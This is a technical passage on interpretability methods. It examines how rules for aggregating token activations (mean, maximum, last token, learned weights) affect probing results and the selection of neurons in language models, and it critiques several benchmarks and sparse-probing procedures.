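If a neuron has an independent 1% chance of activating strongly on each token, its maximum activation will be high in about 21% of 24-token texts and 99% of 512-token texts. Suppose a researcher compared 512-token French speeches with 24-token English comments. A neuron unrelated to French would have a high maximum in nearly every French text but only about a fifth of the English ones, so the researcher could mistake it for a French neuron.

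The problem is probably smaller for Suau and colleagues, who compared sentences from a single collection. Researchers can also control for length directly. When Agarwal's benchmark pairs a passage with a rewritten version that lacks the concept, it limits their difference in length to 25 tokens so that length doesn't reveal which one contains the concept.

Length also affects how large a signal must be to stand out. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the largest of 24 noise values is typically around 2, and the largest of 512 is around 3. Neuron A's activation of 6 is well above both. Neuron B's constant 0.5 raises the maximum over 512 tokens from about 3 to 3.5, which is easy to miss. It also raises the mean by 0.5, which is easy to detect because the noise in the mean is only about 0.04.

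### Joining activations from different tokens

The elementwise maximum can also cause errors in a probe that uses several neurons, because it treats each neuron separately and can therefore combine activations from different tokens.

Suppose three polysemantic neurons all have activation 1 on "social security", and each also has activation 1 on a different second phrase: "blood pressure", "living room" or "side effects". A probe that adds the three activations at a single token gets 3 for "social security" and 1 for each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. If a passage contains the other three phrases but not "social security", the sum never exceeds 1 at any token. But each neuron's maximum over the passage is 1, so a probe that adds the maxima gets 3 and wrongly detects "social security".

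Averaging each neuron's activations over tokens discards information about which neurons were active at the same token. If two neurons are each active at 1 on half the tokens, both means are 0.5 whether the neurons are active together or on alternate tokens. Averaging the product of their activations at each token can preserve this information, since the result is 0.5 if the two neurons are always active together and 0 if they never are. Sarfati and colleagues use a version of this method, called a covariance probe. A layer with 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs, so they first compress the activations into a small number of trained combinations. The result can show which combinations occur together, but it no longer identifies individual neurons.

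A simpler solution is to score each token first and then take the maximum score. In the example with three neurons, the highest score in the passage without "social security" is then 1, which is below the threshold.

### Averaging before or after the probe

The order makes no difference if the rule is the mean and the probe's score is linear. For neuron weights v and a constant b,

v · [(1/n) Σ_t a(t)] + b = (1/n) Σ_t [v · a(t) + b]

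because each side adds up the same products. Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled probes score every token and then average. This gives the same total as averaging the activations first, and it also provides a score for each token, which they display as a heatmap. A researcher can use these scores to see whether a supposed French probe gets its result from nouns, names or the whole passage, at no extra cost.

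The equation applies to a probe with fixed weights. A probe trained on passage averages can have different weights from one trained on individual tokens, because the two datasets contain different examples.

Averaging token scores before applying a sigmoid can give a different result from averaging after it. Suppose four tokens have scores of 8, −2, −2 and −2. Their average is 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.62. Applying the sigmoid to each token first gives about 1.00, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the passage counts as positive only if the scores are averaged first. Applying the sigmoid first limits each token's contribution, which reduces the effect of outliers but dilutes a strong signal on one token even further.

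### Positive and negative values that cancel

Scores of +0.8 at one position and −0.8 at another sum to zero, the same total as for a component that has no effect anywhere. Haklay and colleagues found that such cancellation changed their rankings of connections. They summed the scores over positions within each example, once with their signs and once as absolute values. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same rule on different subsets of the data.

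*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that cancellation across positions removed 7–13% of the total size of the scores in five models. The two results are compatible because a modest overall loss can still change the ranking of connections whose effects have mixed signs.

Both studies concern connections in circuits, and cancellation is not always a risk for neuron activations. GELU activations cannot go below about −0.17, so strong activations in the Pythia models cannot cancel one another. The final values of neurons in a gated MLP can cancel, and so can probe scores.

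Taking absolute values before averaging prevents cancellation but discards the sign, so a neuron with activations of +0.8 and −0.8 on two tokens gets the same average as one with +0.8 on both. Averaging the positive and negative values separately keeps both but requires two numbers per neuron. Haklay and colleagues instead score each position separately. When sentences differ in length, they divide each sentence into spans with the same roles, such as the subject, and add up the scores within each span, so values can still cancel within a span but not between spans.

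### Giving every token the label of its span

A researcher can avoid combining activations by sampling tokens at random from the span and giving each one the span's label. A token from a French speech then becomes an example of "French", even if it is a number or a comma. Gurnee and colleagues did this for paper titles, but note that the approach depends on the relevant neuron being active on every token of the feature.

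If the neuron is active only on nouns, which again make up 20% of the tokens, then 80% of the examples labelled "French" have no activation. The neuron should be inactive on a comma, but a probe that uses only this neuron can identify at most a fifth of the positive examples. A search could rank it below a neuron that is less reliable but active more often, even though the noun neuron's mean activation over a whole passage would detect French very well.

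The low score is still informative, because a neuron that fires only on French tokens but misses most of them probably represents something narrower than French. Averaging would have hidden this. Sampling therefore preserves specificity but makes some useful neurons harder to find.

Treating each token as a separate example can make a dataset look larger than it is. Five hundred tokens from one speech share a speaker and a subject, so they amount to far fewer than 500 independent examples. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the speech.

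### What learned weights repair and what they add

Learned weights can reduce dilution even if the researcher doesn't know which tokens matter. Neuron A has activation 6 on one of 24 tokens. If the softmax receives a score of 5 for that token and 0 for the others, the token gets 87% of the weight, and the combined value for A is 5.2 instead of 0.25. The value for B remains 0.5, because the weights add up to 1 and B has the same activation on every token.

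How far this works depends on the design. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) uses a tanh function to keep each token's score between −1 and 1, so one token can have at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. A single token can get up to 24% of the weight in a 24-token span, but only 1.4% in a 512-token passage. The combined value for A would then be at most 0.09, still well below B's 0.5. Sarfati and colleagues' formula has no such limit, so it can put nearly all the weight on one token.

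This flexibility requires extra parameters. The mean and the maximum have none, whereas learned weights need one for every activation in the layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro's version, which combines both tokens and layers, adds about 100,000 parameters to a model with three billion. Though small relative to the model, that number is large for a dataset of a few thousand labelled passages, so training may find weights that fit the examples by accident. Bajwa and Poesio train their attention probe three times from different random starting points and average the scores, which makes the result less dependent on any one run but doesn't help if every run learns the same shortcut.

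Such a shortcut may be a single token. If most of the French training passages were parliamentary speeches containing "Monsieur", the weights could concentrate on that word. The search would then find a neuron for "Monsieur", and the probe would fail on French recipes. Testing on more speeches would not expose the mistake, because it would only show up in a different kind of French text.

Learned weights can also mislead a search for individual neurons. The weight on each token depends on the activations of all the neurons in the layer, so the weights themselves can carry information about the feature. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on commas in any language. If the learned weights are highest on commas in French texts and on nouns in English ones, the neuron's combined value will be high for French and low for English. A one-neuron probe would then identify a comma neuron as a French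 neuron. The mean and the maximum cannot cause this error, because they calculate each neuron's value only from its own activations.

### Matching the rule to the feature

| Rule | Suitable feature | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| First token | The start of a span, or a word the model is about to complete | Gives the same value for spans that begin alike and continue differently |
| Last token | A word, name or fixed phrase | Misses neurons that were active earlier, and depends on what the last token is |
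| Mean | A property of many tokens in a long passage | Dilutes short signals, and gives a noun neuron the same value as a weaker neuron active on all French tokens |
| Elementwise maximum | A strong signal at an unknown position | Increases with length, and joins neurons that were active at different tokens |
| Firing share | A property that turns a neuron on for many tokens | Ignores the size of activations and all negative values |
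| Learned weights | A signal on a few tokens that have something in common | Fits one token in the training data, or credits a neuron with information in the weights |
| Sampled tokens with the span's label | A property to which a neuron responds on nearly every token | Labels tokens as positive where the neuron has no reason to fire |

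## How much the choice of aggregation changes measured results

Most studies that compare aggregation rules test residual stream vectors or the connections between a model's components rather than neurons, so their results apply to neuron searches only by analogy. One exception is the work on language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where replacing firing shares with full distributions of activations changed which neurons the search selected and how much damage ablating them did.

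The analogy is imperfect because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so the largest value of one of its coordinates means less than a neuron's strongest activation. The probes in these studies also use every coordinate at once (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), so if an aggregation rule blurs the signal in one coordinate, the probe can often recover it from others. A probe limited to one neuron can't do this, so the choice of rule may matter more for single neurons than the figures below suggest.

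### Within a word

Researchers first encountered the problem in single words that a tokenizer had split into pieces. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared ways of combining the pieces in two BERT-style models. For morphology, such as the case of a noun or the tense of a verb, using only the first piece worked worst and learned attention weights over the pieces worked best. For part of speech, however, attention did almost as badly as using only the first piece.

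Probing a word's first piece probably works badly for morphology because many languages mark grammar at the end of a word. Information moves in both directions in BERT-style models, so the first piece's representation could also reflect the ending, but the ending is evidently harder to decode from there.

*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) compares mT5, which reads pieces of words, with ByT5, which reads text byte by byte. For mT5, using the last piece of a word gave a score of 82.57, while averaging all the pieces gave 75.28. This fits the patching evidence from GPT-style models that the last token is a good place to read a word, though the two kinds of experiment measure different things.

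### Nineteen rules on the same passages

The broadest comparison for whole passages is Agarwal's benchmark, which covers 19 rules, 17 concepts and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Some concepts, such as academic or bureaucratic writing, are styles that show in nearly every sentence. Others, such as hedging or conditional statements, depend on a few words. For 15 of the 17 concepts, the passages are 300 to 500 tokens long.

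For most concepts, a linear probe learns from about 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it. The passages and the layer stay the same while the aggregation rule changes. For each model, Agarwal used the layer where plain averaging worked best, which may give averaging a small advantage. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe rates a random passage with the concept above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

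These are the scores of 11 of the rules, averaged over all 17 concepts:

| Rule | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Weights from the model's own attention | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.770 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of the last piece of each word | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.769 |
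| Mean of content words | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.768 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| One random token | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Elementwise maximum | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| Mean of tokens in names | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.738 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The first token fails because it is the same marker in every text and nothing comes before it, so its vector is the same for every passage. The other ten rules are within about 0.04 of one another. On average, the mean beats the last token by only 0.006, less than the uncertainty of about 0.01 that Agarwal gives for an average over all the concepts. The order also varies by model, with the last token ahead of the mean on Llama and behind it on the other two.

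At this scale, averaging only the last token of each word gives almost the same score as averaging every token, presumably because most words in an English passage are a single token.

Averages over 17 concepts conceal larger differences. On six of the concepts, most rules score above 0.90, so there is little left to gain. The differences are easier to see in harder cases, such as these three concepts in Llama:

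| Rule | Sentiment of film reviews | Frustration | Conditional statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.693 |
| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.748 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.592 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.416 |
| Mean of four segment means | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.492 |
| Elementwise maximum | 0.839 | 0.809 | 0.465 |

For film reviews, the last token scores 0.056 higher than the mean. On average the mean scores higher, but the film-review gap is nearly ten times as large as the average one. Reviewers often end with a verdict, which would favour the last few tokens. The last token can also collect information from the whole review through attention. These results don't show how much each explanation contributes. For frustration, every rule in the table except the maximum gives nearly the same score.

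Agarwal reports that the segment rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on every concept of medium difficulty in every model, but the full results for Llama contradict this. In those results, the last token leads by 0.037 on film reviews and 0.200 on conditional statements, and the segment rule leads by only 0.007 on frustration.

### Scores below chance

Mean aggregation scores 0.416 on conditional statements. A probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so failure to learn the concept doesn't explain a score this low. Five other concepts also average close to 0.5 or well below it, including causation at 0.389 and hedging at 0.405. Agarwal describes these concepts as near chance and concludes that the models don't represent them well enough for any aggregation rule to help.

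The way the passages were made suggests another explanation. For hedging, causation, conditional statements and four more concepts, each passage without the concept is a rewrite of one that has it. If the probe trains on a passage full of conditional statements and is tested on the version without them, it may recognise the nearly identical text and wrongly give the second version a high score. If this happens often enough, the probe's overall score falls below 0.5. Keeping both versions on the same side of the train/test split would prevent this.

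If this explanation is right, the scores on these concepts partly measure how well each rule's vector identifies the individual passage. An average over 400 tokens is likely to identify a passage better than its last token does, so the average's score would be lowered more. This could explain why the last token scores so much higher on conditional statements. That one concept also accounts for the last token's overall lead over the mean in Llama, since the last token is behind by about 0.007 over the other 16 concepts.

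The problem also affects the winning rule, the segment rule. In Llama, more than half of its lead over the plain mean comes from conditional statements, causation and hedging, and both rules score below 0.5 on all three.

Agarwal defines the segment rule as dividing the passage into four equal segments, averaging each one and then averaging the four results. With 400 tokens, this gives the same vector as the plain mean, because each segment has 100 tokens. With 301 tokens, the segments have 76, 76, 76 and 73 tokens, and each token's weight differs from its weight in the plain mean by about 3% at most. Such a small change should not raise the score on film reviews from the mean's 0.878 to the segment rule's 0.898, so the code may do something different from the written definition.

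Two other results also suggest that the code may not match the written definitions. Agarwal defines the first-token rule and a rule modelled on BERT's opening summary token identically, yet they score 0.50 and 0.66. The rule that reads one random token scores 0.877 on film reviews in Llama, almost the same as the mean of all tokens. This would be surprising for a single token, but not if the code averages several random ones.

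Agarwal also ranks the 19 rules within each concept and model. The average rank is 4.7 for the segment rule, 7.0 for the mean and 13.1 for the last token. The first token ranks slightly better than the last, at 13.0, even though its vector contains no information about the passage. Its score of 0.5 outranks any rule that scores below chance, so these ranks are a poor guide to which rule is more useful.

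By the benchmark's figures, two average ranks must differ by at least 8.07 for the difference to be statistically significant. The last-token rule therefore differs significantly from the segment rule but not from the plain mean. Only 15 pairs of rules differ by that much in the published ranks, whereas Agarwal reports 77 significant pairs.

The benchmark is still useful for its breadth and for its results on individual concepts that score well above chance. It gives no good reason to prefer segment means, and it doesn't settle whether the mean or the last token is the better default. It also suggests that other choices can matter more, since changing the method for deriving a direction from the labelled vectors moved the average score by 0.147, about nine times the difference between the segment rule and the last token.

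### Sentences about companies

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared the last token, the mean and the maximum on much shorter texts. It used sentences from company reports and news articles, 2,000 for each of three topics, which human experts had labelled for whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. The four models ranged from 8 to 31 billion parameters.

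For each rule, the researchers trained linear classifiers on that rule's own vectors, one at almost every layer, and then trained another classifier to combine the layers' scores. Using the last token gave the highest accuracy on environmental sentences (95.1%), while taking the maximum gave the highest on social (92.2%) and governance (86.4%) sentences.

The results for individual models show how firm these wins are. The figures are percentages of sentences classified correctly in cross-validation:

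| Model | Environmental, last token | Environmental, maximum | Social, last token | Social, mean | Social, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 95.1 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 94.3 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.9 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.0 |

On environmental sentences, the last token and the maximum are nearly tied. Each scores higher in two models, and no difference exceeds 0.4 points. On social sentences, the maximum is best and the last token is worst in all four models, with gaps of 0.7 to 1.9 points. This order did not fully hold when the researchers trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500 others. The last token beat the maximum by 1.4 points in Gemma, while the maximum stayed ahead in the other three models.

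The maximum may suit social sentences because one phrase, such as "parental leave", can be enough to determine the label. A sentence also has far fewer tokens than a 400-token passage, so the maximum is less likely to pick up a stray activation. Hazenoot and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Their last token is also unusual because it comes from the prompt rather than the sentence being studied. They placed each sentence in a prompt that usually included a question about the topic and ended with a cue such as "Final answer:", so the model is about to answer at the last token. A search at that position could find neurons that help the model output "yes" rather than neurons that respond to the topic.

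The researchers tried seven wordings of the prompt for governance sentences in three of the models. The accuracy of the last-token probe varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points between wordings, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points for the mean-pooled probe. The last-token probe did worst when the prompt was just the bare sentence. For the last-token rule, changing the prompt made more difference than switching to a different rule did in most of the comparisons above.

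The researchers also tested whether the probe's score reflected how much of a paragraph was about a topic, rather than whether a sentence was about it. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with k sentences about the topic and computed the rank correlation between k and the score. This correlation is 1 when the score always increases with k and 0 when there is no such tendency.

The mean-pooled probes had correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. The rule with the best validation accuracy for each model and topic, usually the last token or the maximum, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.89. This is expected, because if four sentences in ten are about the topic, they contribute about four times as much to the mean as one sentence does, whereas the maximum may barely change after the first. So the best rule for detecting a topic was often not the best for measuring how much of it was present.

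### Directions fitted at the last token

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the last token separated the labels better than the maximum over tokens in all six combinations of model and concept. The concepts were whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive, and the models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

Their method may have favoured this outcome. Instead of training a probe by trial and error, they calculated a direction w from a formula:

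w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors for texts with and without the concept, Σ describes how much the vectors vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ controls how much this variation affects w. When λ is very large, w points from one average to the other, while smaller values give less weight to directions in which texts with the same label differ a lot. A text's score is w · h, where h is its vector.

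The formula uses only vectors from the last token, so it finds a direction that separates last tokens but does nothing to keep scores at other tokens low. Suppose the last token scores about 2 for true answers and −2 for false ones, while other tokens score anywhere from −4 to 4 for reasons unrelated to truth. The maximum over a 20-token answer would be close to 4 in both cases, hiding the difference at the last token. A direction fitted to separate the maxima might do much better.

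Scoring tokens with a last-token direction and then taking the maximum puts the maximum rule at a disadvantage. Hazenoot and colleagues avoided this by fitting a new probe for each aggregation rule, which could explain much of the apparent conflict with their results. The texts also differ. Whether a statement is true usually depends on how its parts fit together, so the model may not represent its truth until the statement is complete, whereas the topic of a sentence may be clear from one phrase.

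The results for reviews agree better across studies. In Agarwal's benchmark, the last token also beat the maximum on film reviews in Llama, by 0.934 to 0.839. Each rule had its own trained probe, so directions fitted at the wrong position can't explain the last token's advantage. The last token therefore seems to be a good choice, at least for sentiment.

Sadeghi and Becker mainly studied a different question, but their answer affects how to interpret all these comparisons. They used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model. They steered by adding the direction to the residual stream, then measured how the output changed. To keep the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

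The best direction for detection was not the best for steering in any of the six combinations. For truthfulness, it shifted the model towards the true answer only 21–64% as much as the simple difference between the averages did. But the simple difference was worse at detection, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89 across the two concepts, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best directions.

Agarwal found a similar mismatch when comparing aggregation rules. Two rules that relied on attention ranked second and third for detection but had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, when used for steering. Plain averaging was more consistent, although the steering effects were small for every rule. An aggregation rule may therefore improve a probe's score without better identifying what the model uses. Similarly, the model may not use a neuron that was chosen for its score.

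### Across positions in a circuit

Aggregation also matters to researchers who look for circuits, the connected components that perform a task. They often give each connection an attribution score, which estimates how much the output would change if the connection carried the signal from a different input:

score ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

In this formula, a is the signal on the original input, a′ is the signal on an altered input, and m measures the output, for example by how much more likely the model is to give the right answer than a wrong one. The derivative ∂m/∂a estimates how sensitive m is to a small change in the signal. The formula gives a separate score at each token position, so methods that use one number per connection have to add up the scores across positions.

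The ranking differences that Haklay and colleagues found affect which connections are included in the circuit. When positive and negative scores cancel, the method can miss connections that the task depends on. Adding up many small effects causes the opposite error, including connections that have a slight effect everywhere but no specific role.

To fix this, they let a connection belong to the circuit at some positions and not at others. For instance, in a sentence about two people, a connection could count only at the second name. For sentences of different lengths, the method uses the spans described earlier, which a language model can propose. The resulting circuits offered a better balance between size and faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The approach requires sentences with a shared structure, so it would not work for a varied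 collection of French speeches.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that 64–74% of the total attribution was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Some of this concentration is inevitable, because components in the final layer can affect the prediction only at that position. Still, a sum over positions mostly reflects what happens there, so a connection that matters only at an earlier name could rank low even if the model would fail without it.

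A neuron also has one attribution score at each position, so a search for neurons by attribution would have the same problem unless it kept the positions separate, as Arora and colleagues do.

### What a test on neurons would need

No aggregation rule is best on every task in these studies. The last token does well on the sentiment of reviews, the maximum on short sentences about social topics, and the mean on how much of a paragraph is about a topic. When texts are long and the concept is a general style, most rules do about equally well. Reasonable rules often differ by only one or two points, but the difference can be several times larger for some concepts, and an average over many concepts won't show which ones.

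A direct test would apply several aggregation rules to the same MLP activations and choose the layer and neurons separately under each rule. If researchers instead chose the layer using the mean, as Agarwal did, the comparison could miss a neuron in an earlier layer that responds at the last token. The test would also need to include fixed phrases, names and whole passages, because models handle them through different mechanisms.

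The results should include which neurons each rule selects, as well as how well they predict the label, because two rules could both reach 95% accuracy with entirely different neurons. Some of this difference would be due to chance. To measure how much, researchers would need to repeat the search with the same rule on different samples of text, as Haklay and colleagues did for connections. If two samples gave lists of 20 neurons sharing 18, while the lists from the mean and the maximum shared only 8, the choice of rule would clearly matter.

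Rewritten versions of a passage should stay together in either the training set or the test set, and so should passages from the same document. Texts with and without the feature should have similar lengths, or taking the maximum will favour neurons that fire at random. After the search, the researchers could check each neuron's activations token by token to find out what it responds to, and ablate it to find out whether the model uses it.

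Comparing aggregation rules is computationally feasible, because a single run over the texts provides the activations for every rule. Agarwal needed about 18 hours of GPU time to extract residual stream vectors from three layers of three models for all 37,693 passages. Storing every MLP activation would take more space, since MLP layers have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. However, researchers could calculate each rule's value during the run and keep only the results.

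## How sparse probing selects neurons, and how its scores can mislead

Once an aggregation rule has reduced each text to one number per neuron, finding a neuron for a feature becomes a classification problem. Gurnee and colleagues solve it with k-sparse probes, which use at most k neurons from a layer. The method is fast enough to run on more than 100 features, but its scores are easy to over-interpret, especially when each example summarizes many tokens.

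### The procedure

For one feature and one layer, the search has six steps:

1. Collect examples with and without the feature, and set some of each aside for testing.
2. Run the model on each example and reduce the layer's activations to one value per neuron.
3. Score each neuron by how much its average differs between the two classes, and keep the 1,024 neurons with the highest scores.
4. Select k of those neurons.
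5. Train a logistic regression that uses only the selected neurons.
6. Test it on the examples set aside in step 1.

The score in step 3 is the mean difference:

s_j = (1/|P|) Σ_{i in P} z_ij − (1/|N|) Σ_{i in N} z_ij

Here z_ij is the value of neuron j on example i, P is the set of examples with the feature, and N is the set without it. This formula keeps the sign of the difference, although Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere describe the score as an absolute difference. Under the signed score, a neuron that becomes inactive in French text would rank near the bottom, even if its inactivity identified French perfectly.

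The logistic regression multiplies each selected neuron's value by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability. With one selected neuron (k = 1), this amounts to setting a threshold on that neuron's value.

Three numbers describe how well the probe does on the test examples. Precision is the share of the examples it marks as positive that really have the feature. Recall is the share of the examples with the feature that it marks as positive. F1 combines the two:

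F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 500 test examples are French, and a probe marks 120 examples as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82.

What counts as a good F1 depends on how common the feature is in the dataset. A probe that marked every example as positive would get 0.67 on the gender data, where half are positive, but only 0.33 on the two-word phrases, where a fifth are.

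### How the study turned spans into examples

Step 2 is where the aggregation rule comes in, and Gurnee and colleagues used a different rule for each kind of feature.

| Feature | Text given to the model | Activations used | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 24 tokens ending in the phrase | Last token | None specific to phrases |
| Human language, programming language, source of the text | 512 tokens | Mean over the sequence, without the first 50 tokens for code | The neuron may fire only under narrower conditions that nobody can know in advance |
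| Facts about people | Up to 128 tokens ending in the name | Surname tokens | First names correlate with properties such as gender |
| LaTeX features, such as titles | First 1,024 tokens of a paper | Random tokens inside the span | Sampling works if the neuron fires on every token of the span |

The reasons for averaging and for random sampling come from a general discussion of multi-token features, not from the descriptions of these datasets. That discussion also cites earlier evidence that, when a model recalls a fact about something with a multi-token name, MLP neurons matter most at the name's last token. This supports the rule for phrases but fits less well with the rule for people, which uses all the surname tokens. The dataset description doesn't specify whether the probe received the average of those tokens or each one separately. If separately, the first piece of a surname would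 count as an example of "athlete" before the model had processed the whole name, which would lower the recall of a good neuron.

Scores obtained under different rules are not directly comparable. An F1 of 0.95 for French means a neuron's average activation over hundreds of tokens identifies the language of a passage. The same score for titles means a neuron's activation identifies individual tokens, which is much harder.

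### Ways of selecting k neurons

Finding the best k neurons exactly is difficult because a layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 10²⁹ sets of eight. The simplest methods score each neuron separately and take the top k. The mean difference used in the filter can also serve as this score. Two other options are the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them, and mutual information, which estimates how much a neuron's value reveals about the label.

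Scoring neurons separately can select several that are active on the same examples. Suppose neurons A and B are active on the same 60% of French examples, C is active on the other 40%, and none of them is active in other languages. A and B have the highest individual scores, but together they cover only 60% of the French examples, while A and C cover all of them.

Other methods avoid this by considering neurons jointly. One trains a probe on all the filtered neurons with an L1 penalty, which pushes many of the weights to zero, and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and retrains on the rest, repeating until k are left. Retraining helps because a neuron's weight depends on which others are in the probe. Two neurons with the same information may share the weight, making both look unimportant,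 but if one is dropped, the other's weight can rise. Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to shrink probes from 256 neurons to one.

Optimal sparse probing searches for the set of k neurons with the lowest training loss. The solver maintains a lower bound on the loss that any set could achieve, and raises this bound until it meets the loss of the best set found so far, which proves that set optimal. To save time, the researchers weakened this guarantee by giving the solver only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopping it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached. The guarantee also applies only to a particular loss on the training data, not to F1 on new examples.

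The table shows the average F1 for several values of k, using the best layer for each model and feature.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
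| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, mean difference does as well as optimal sparse probing in a tiny fraction of the time. Methods that consider neurons jointly outperform the simpler ones as k grows, as one would expect if the simpler methods select overlapping neurons. The comparison omits adaptive thresholding, although the study relied on it for its results on model size.

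The score of 0.573 for one random neuron is surprisingly high. This may be partly because the researchers applied the filter before training any probes, so the random neurons probably came from the 1,024 that passed it. Taking the best layer also raises the score, since each method gets between 6 and 32 attempts. The researchers chose that layer by its score on the held-out examples and then reported the same score, which slightly inflates all the figures in the table.

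### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

A high F1 could come from a good choice of neurons or from a classifier that performs well even on poorly chosen ones. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) shows how easily researchers can confuse the two. Antverg and Belinkov studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 values in the vector that a full layer outputs for a word, not MLP activations. When the tokenizer split a word, they averaged the vectors of its tokens.

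Earlier studies had ranked neurons with a classifier and then judged the ranking by the accuracy of that same classifier. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each ranking with two classifiers, one linear and one that models each neuron's values with a normal distribution. They also tested random rankings and reversed rankings, which put the supposedly least useful neurons first.

In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one classifier using a random or reversed ranking of neurons beat the other using its own best ranking. With only a few neurons, the linear classifier was also more accurate using the normal-distribution classifier's ranking than using its own. Memorisation was part of the explanation. The normal-distribution classifier was better at learning random labels attached to words, so some of its accuracy on the real task could have come from remembering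 each word's label.

Gurnee and colleagues reduce this problem by training the same kind of logistic regression after every selection method, so that differences in F1 mostly reflect the choice of neurons. A probe with one neuron can also memorise very little. They argue that the guarantee of optimal sparse probing reduces the problem further, but the guarantee covers only the 50 neurons given to the solver. If mean difference has already removed the best neuron, the solver can prove only that its choice is the best of those left.

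### What the filter can remove

The filter works on the aggregated values, so a neuron whose signal is lost in averaging may never reach the probe. Gurnee and colleagues do not test for this, but it follows from the order of the steps.

Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on one, two or three tokens of every 512-token French passage and is inactive in every other language. Its average activation per passage is between 0.012 and 0.035 in French and 0 elsewhere, so a threshold of 0.005 would identify French perfectly. But its mean difference is only about 0.02. If 1,024 other neurons have larger differences, perhaps because they respond to topics more common in the French speeches, the filter removes this neuron. Under the maximum rule, its mean difference would be 6, and it would almost certainly pass.

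In this example, the average still contains the information. The neuron fails the mean-difference filter because mean difference ignores how consistent a difference is. The F-statistic would rank it highly, but the study used the F-statistic only to rank neurons that had passed the filter. The nearly identical scores of the two methods therefore don't show that the filter is harmless.

The risk grows with model size. The filter keeps half of the 2,048 neurons in each layer of the smallest Pythia model, but only a sixteenth of the 16,384 in each layer of the largest. The 50 candidates for optimal sparse probing are only 0.3% of a layer that size. Filtering by the F-statistic, or filtering separately under several aggregation rules, would take little compute and make such losses less likely.

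### Neurons broader or narrower than the label

Precision and recall can show how a neuron differs from the feature the researcher had in mind. If a neuron fires on nearly all examples of the feature but also on many other inputs, it may represent something broader or be polysemantic. If it fires almost only on examples of the feature but misses many of them, it may represent something narrower.

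Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns among verbs in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. One neuron had high recall but low precision for passive verbs because it fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles used to describe a noun. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a category in a standard grammar, though both follow recognisable patterns.

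These are single-token features. Recall is a less reliable way to detect a narrow neuron when each example is an average over a passage, because even a neuron that responds only to French nouns can fire in nearly every French passage and so have a recall close to 1.

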